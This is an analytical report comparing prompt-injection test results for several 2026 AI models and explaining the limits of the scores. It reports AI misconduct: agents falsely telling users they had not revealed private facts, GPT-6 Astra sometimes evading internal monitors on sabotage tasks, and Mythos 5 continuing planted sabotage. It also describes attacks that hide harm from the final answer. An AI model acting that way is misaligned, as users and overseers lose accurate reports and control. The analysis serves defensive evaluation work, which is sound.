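For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used 1,810 attacks from arenas held in the first four months of 2026. OpenAI describes the version of Astra that Gray Swan tested as "safeguards-enabled", so the score may not reflect the model alone.

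Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% don't show that Astra is four times as easy to mislead, because the two companies may have used different attacks and different safeguards. Gray Swan draws its attacks from successive arenas, and a later selection can contain stronger ones. Each company's figures are better evidence of its own progress than of how it compares with the other.

### OpenAI's own tests

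OpenAI tests two kinds of prompt injection with GPT-Red, an AI system it built to find successful attacks. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the instructions of OpenAI or the application's developer. An indirect attack arrives in outside content, like a supplier's email.

OpenAI added results for GPT-5.6 to the model's system card in the summer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported in August that direct attacks seldom worked, but indirect attacks, which arrive through tools and outside content, succeeded more often.

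According to its later card, Astra resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, whereas the earlier model, evidently GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted 96.23% of indirect attacks. The share of indirect attacks that succeeded thus fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. These figures are averages per attack, not the chance that at least one of several attacks works, so they aren't directly comparable with Gray Swan's scores.

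Gray Swan's success rates within 15 attempts can be roughly converted to rates per attempt for comparison with OpenAI's results. If every attempt had the same chance of success, 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra would correspond to about 2.1% and 0.6% per attempt. Gray Swan's attacks would then succeed about 3.5 times as often against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Astra, compared with 18 times as often for OpenAI's own attacks.

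Part of the gap may come from training. OpenAI used GPT-Red both to produce attacks for training Astra and to evaluate the result, so Astra may have become especially good at resisting the kinds of attack that GPT-Red finds. For a separate test of harmful requests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model it had kept out of training, which is a better check on whether resistance generalises. OpenAI reports no such split for prompt injection in the card. The conversion is only approximate, because real scenarios differ in difficulty, but this imprecision alone seems unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

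An outside test therefore measures Astra's progress better, and it still shows a large improvement. OpenAI has also retired two of its older tests, one for connected services and one for search and function calls, because recent models score near the maximum on both.

Robustness can also vary within one generation of models. OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) in October. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones. If the indirect test was the same as Astra's, attacks succeeded against Sol nearly 14 times as often, at 2.87% compared with 0.21%. A company that switches its purchasing assistant from Astra to Sol would need to test the assistant again, even though both models are called GPT-6.

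### Browser and coding tests of Claude

Anthropic found no successful attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, which led The Decoder to suggest that the company may have solved browser-based prompt injection. The test covered agents in Anthropic's own software, so a developer who connects Opus 5 to a different browser tool, with other permissions and without Anthropic's safeguards, can't assume the same result.

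Opus 5's resistance to attack depended on the setting. It had no failures in the browser test, but in the Gray Swan test, which covered coding, connected tools and computer use, an attacker had an estimated 2.0% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. An agent that runs commands or sends messages gives an attacker different opportunities from one that only reads and clicks on web pages.

Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a coding test from Anthropic's June system card in which an adaptive attacker could make 200 attempts per scenario. The attack success rate was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

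The 0.41% figure is probably the share of individual attempts that succeeded. If it were the share of scenarios that the attacker ever broke, the test would need more than 240 scenarios for even one broken scenario to give a rate that low. At 0.41% per attempt, 200 attempts per scenario would produce an average of 0.8 successes per scenario. The successes could all come from a few weak scenarios, or many scenarios could each fail once. The second pattern would be worse for a company whose agent faces a determined attacker.

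### Attacks that leave no sign in the answer

Suppose the assistant sends a competitor's prices to the supplier and then tells the manager it has answered the question about late deliveries. The statement is true, so the manager has no reason to check the sent mail. An attack that the agent reports in its final answer is less dangerous, because the manager can warn the competitor, change passwords or stop the next step.

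The March 2026 study of a public competition, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, examined this problem. Participants had to make an agent carry out a harmful action and also keep any sign of it out of the final answer. This is a stricter definition of success than most benchmarks use:

P(harm and concealment) = P(harm) × P(concealment | harm)

If an attack causes harm in 5% of attempts and the agent's answer hides it in 60% of those, the concealed success rate is 3%. A test that counts only concealed successes will therefore give a lower figure than one that counts every harmful action, for the same agent and attacks. A low concealed success rate can mean that the agent prevents the harm by refusing to act, or that it causes the harm and then tells the user.

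Cross cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers use indirect prompt injection to extract data without any action by the user. Even an honest final answer would come too late to stop a message the agent had already sent.

Agents may give misleading answers without being told to. In Shahriar and colleagues' tests, which involved no malicious text, agents that had revealed a private fact often assured the user that they hadn't. A company therefore needs a record of the agent's actions that a person or program can check without relying on the agent's own account.

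OpenAI now monitors all use of Astra with tools outside the company, mainly to detect misaligned behaviour by the model itself. The monitoring could also detect harmful actions caused by an injection, but the prompt-injection scores don't measure how often it would. OpenAI reports that Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when testers asked it to do certain sabotage tasks.

### Is prompt injection solved?

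According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Seven months later, no attacks succeeded in Anthropic's browser test. That result doesn't contradict OpenAI's statement, because a product can withstand every attack in a particular test even if a complete solution is impossible.

There is good evidence that manipulation has become a much smaller problem. The leading companies now train their models to resist it and publish the results. Scores on both Gray Swan's and OpenAI's tests have improved by more than a factor of two between successive models. In August 2025, the security expert Bruce Schneier said, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). He also thought that most developers were pretending the problem didn't exist, which is no longer true of the leading companies.

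For ordinary browsing, the remaining risk may already be low. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on about one web page in 100,000, so an agent that read a million randomly chosen pages would encounter about ten of them. If these succeeded as often as OpenAI's test attacks on Astra (0.21% of the time), the expected number of successful attacks would be about 0.02. Most planted instructions on real pages are also cruder than the attacks in that test.

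An attacker with a specific target, such as a supplier who wants the purchasing assistant to reveal a competitor's prices, can write emails for that task and send more than one. If each email independently had a 0.21% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 would succeed is about 19%. It would be higher if this task were one of the easier ones to attack.

Zero successful attacks in 129 scenarios doesn't settle how well Opus 5 withstands manipulation either, since that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.9%. The model's failures on Gray Swan's benchmark are more informative because they show that some attacks still work against it in other settings.

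New tests still find weaknesses. PromptArmor, a security company, built *FrontierBreach* around long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company generates attacks from methods its researchers have seen in real incidents. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them.

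PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, and describes FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark whose attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has a commercial reason to emphasise them, while model developers have a reason to emphasise robustness. Even a few successes show that Gemini 4 Carbon isn't immune, but they don't show how often a real attacker would succeed.

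On this evidence, browser injection is close to solved for casual attacks on the best-protected products, but not for determined attackers or for agents in general. A higher test score suggests that failure is less likely, but guaranteeing safety requires a defence that doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. Designs such as CaMeL provide that guarantee against attacks that add steps to the agent's plan, because they keep outside text away from the model that writes it.

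### What the scores leave untested

The headline scores mostly cover one kind of access, in which an attacker writes content containing an instruction for an agent to read. They don't show whether an agent would catch false information, such as a wrong account number in an email.

OpenAI also tested how Astra handles confusing situations in realistic email, messaging and sales applications, where requests were ambiguous, resources looked similar and permissions were complicated. With its usual policy on when to ask for confirmation, Astra caused an unintended outcome in 3.0% of cases, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Unauthorised transactions occurred in 4.3% of the relevant cases and data leaks in 4.5%. OpenAI made these tasks deliberately difficult, so the rates don't describe normal use. But an attacker who can write to an agent can make its task more confusing, and a benchmark of planted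 commands would not measure the effect.

Text already in the agent's environment has received less attention. In one OpenAI experiment, an agent with no internet connection could reach a simulated message board in its local browser cache. The board already contained messages encouraging the agent to disclose private information or approve improper access. Both models tested found the board in at least 97.5% of runs.

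| Model | Engaged with the message board | Followed its improper instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 0% |

This is a clear improvement, but the messages came from unknown agents, which a careful model has reason to distrust. An altered project file or memory entry carries more authority, and the message-board result doesn't show whether Astra would question a file that its user normally controls.

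An agent that resists prompt injection can still be vulnerable to forged history. Mythos 5 set a record for resistance on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, but it was far more likely than the earlier Claude models to continue sabotage planted in its history.

The scores also give little information about delayed attacks and none about rollback, because a restored file contains no planted instruction for the model to refuse. They don't measure what a passive reader could learn either, so an agent with a perfect score may still send its tools private details they don't need.
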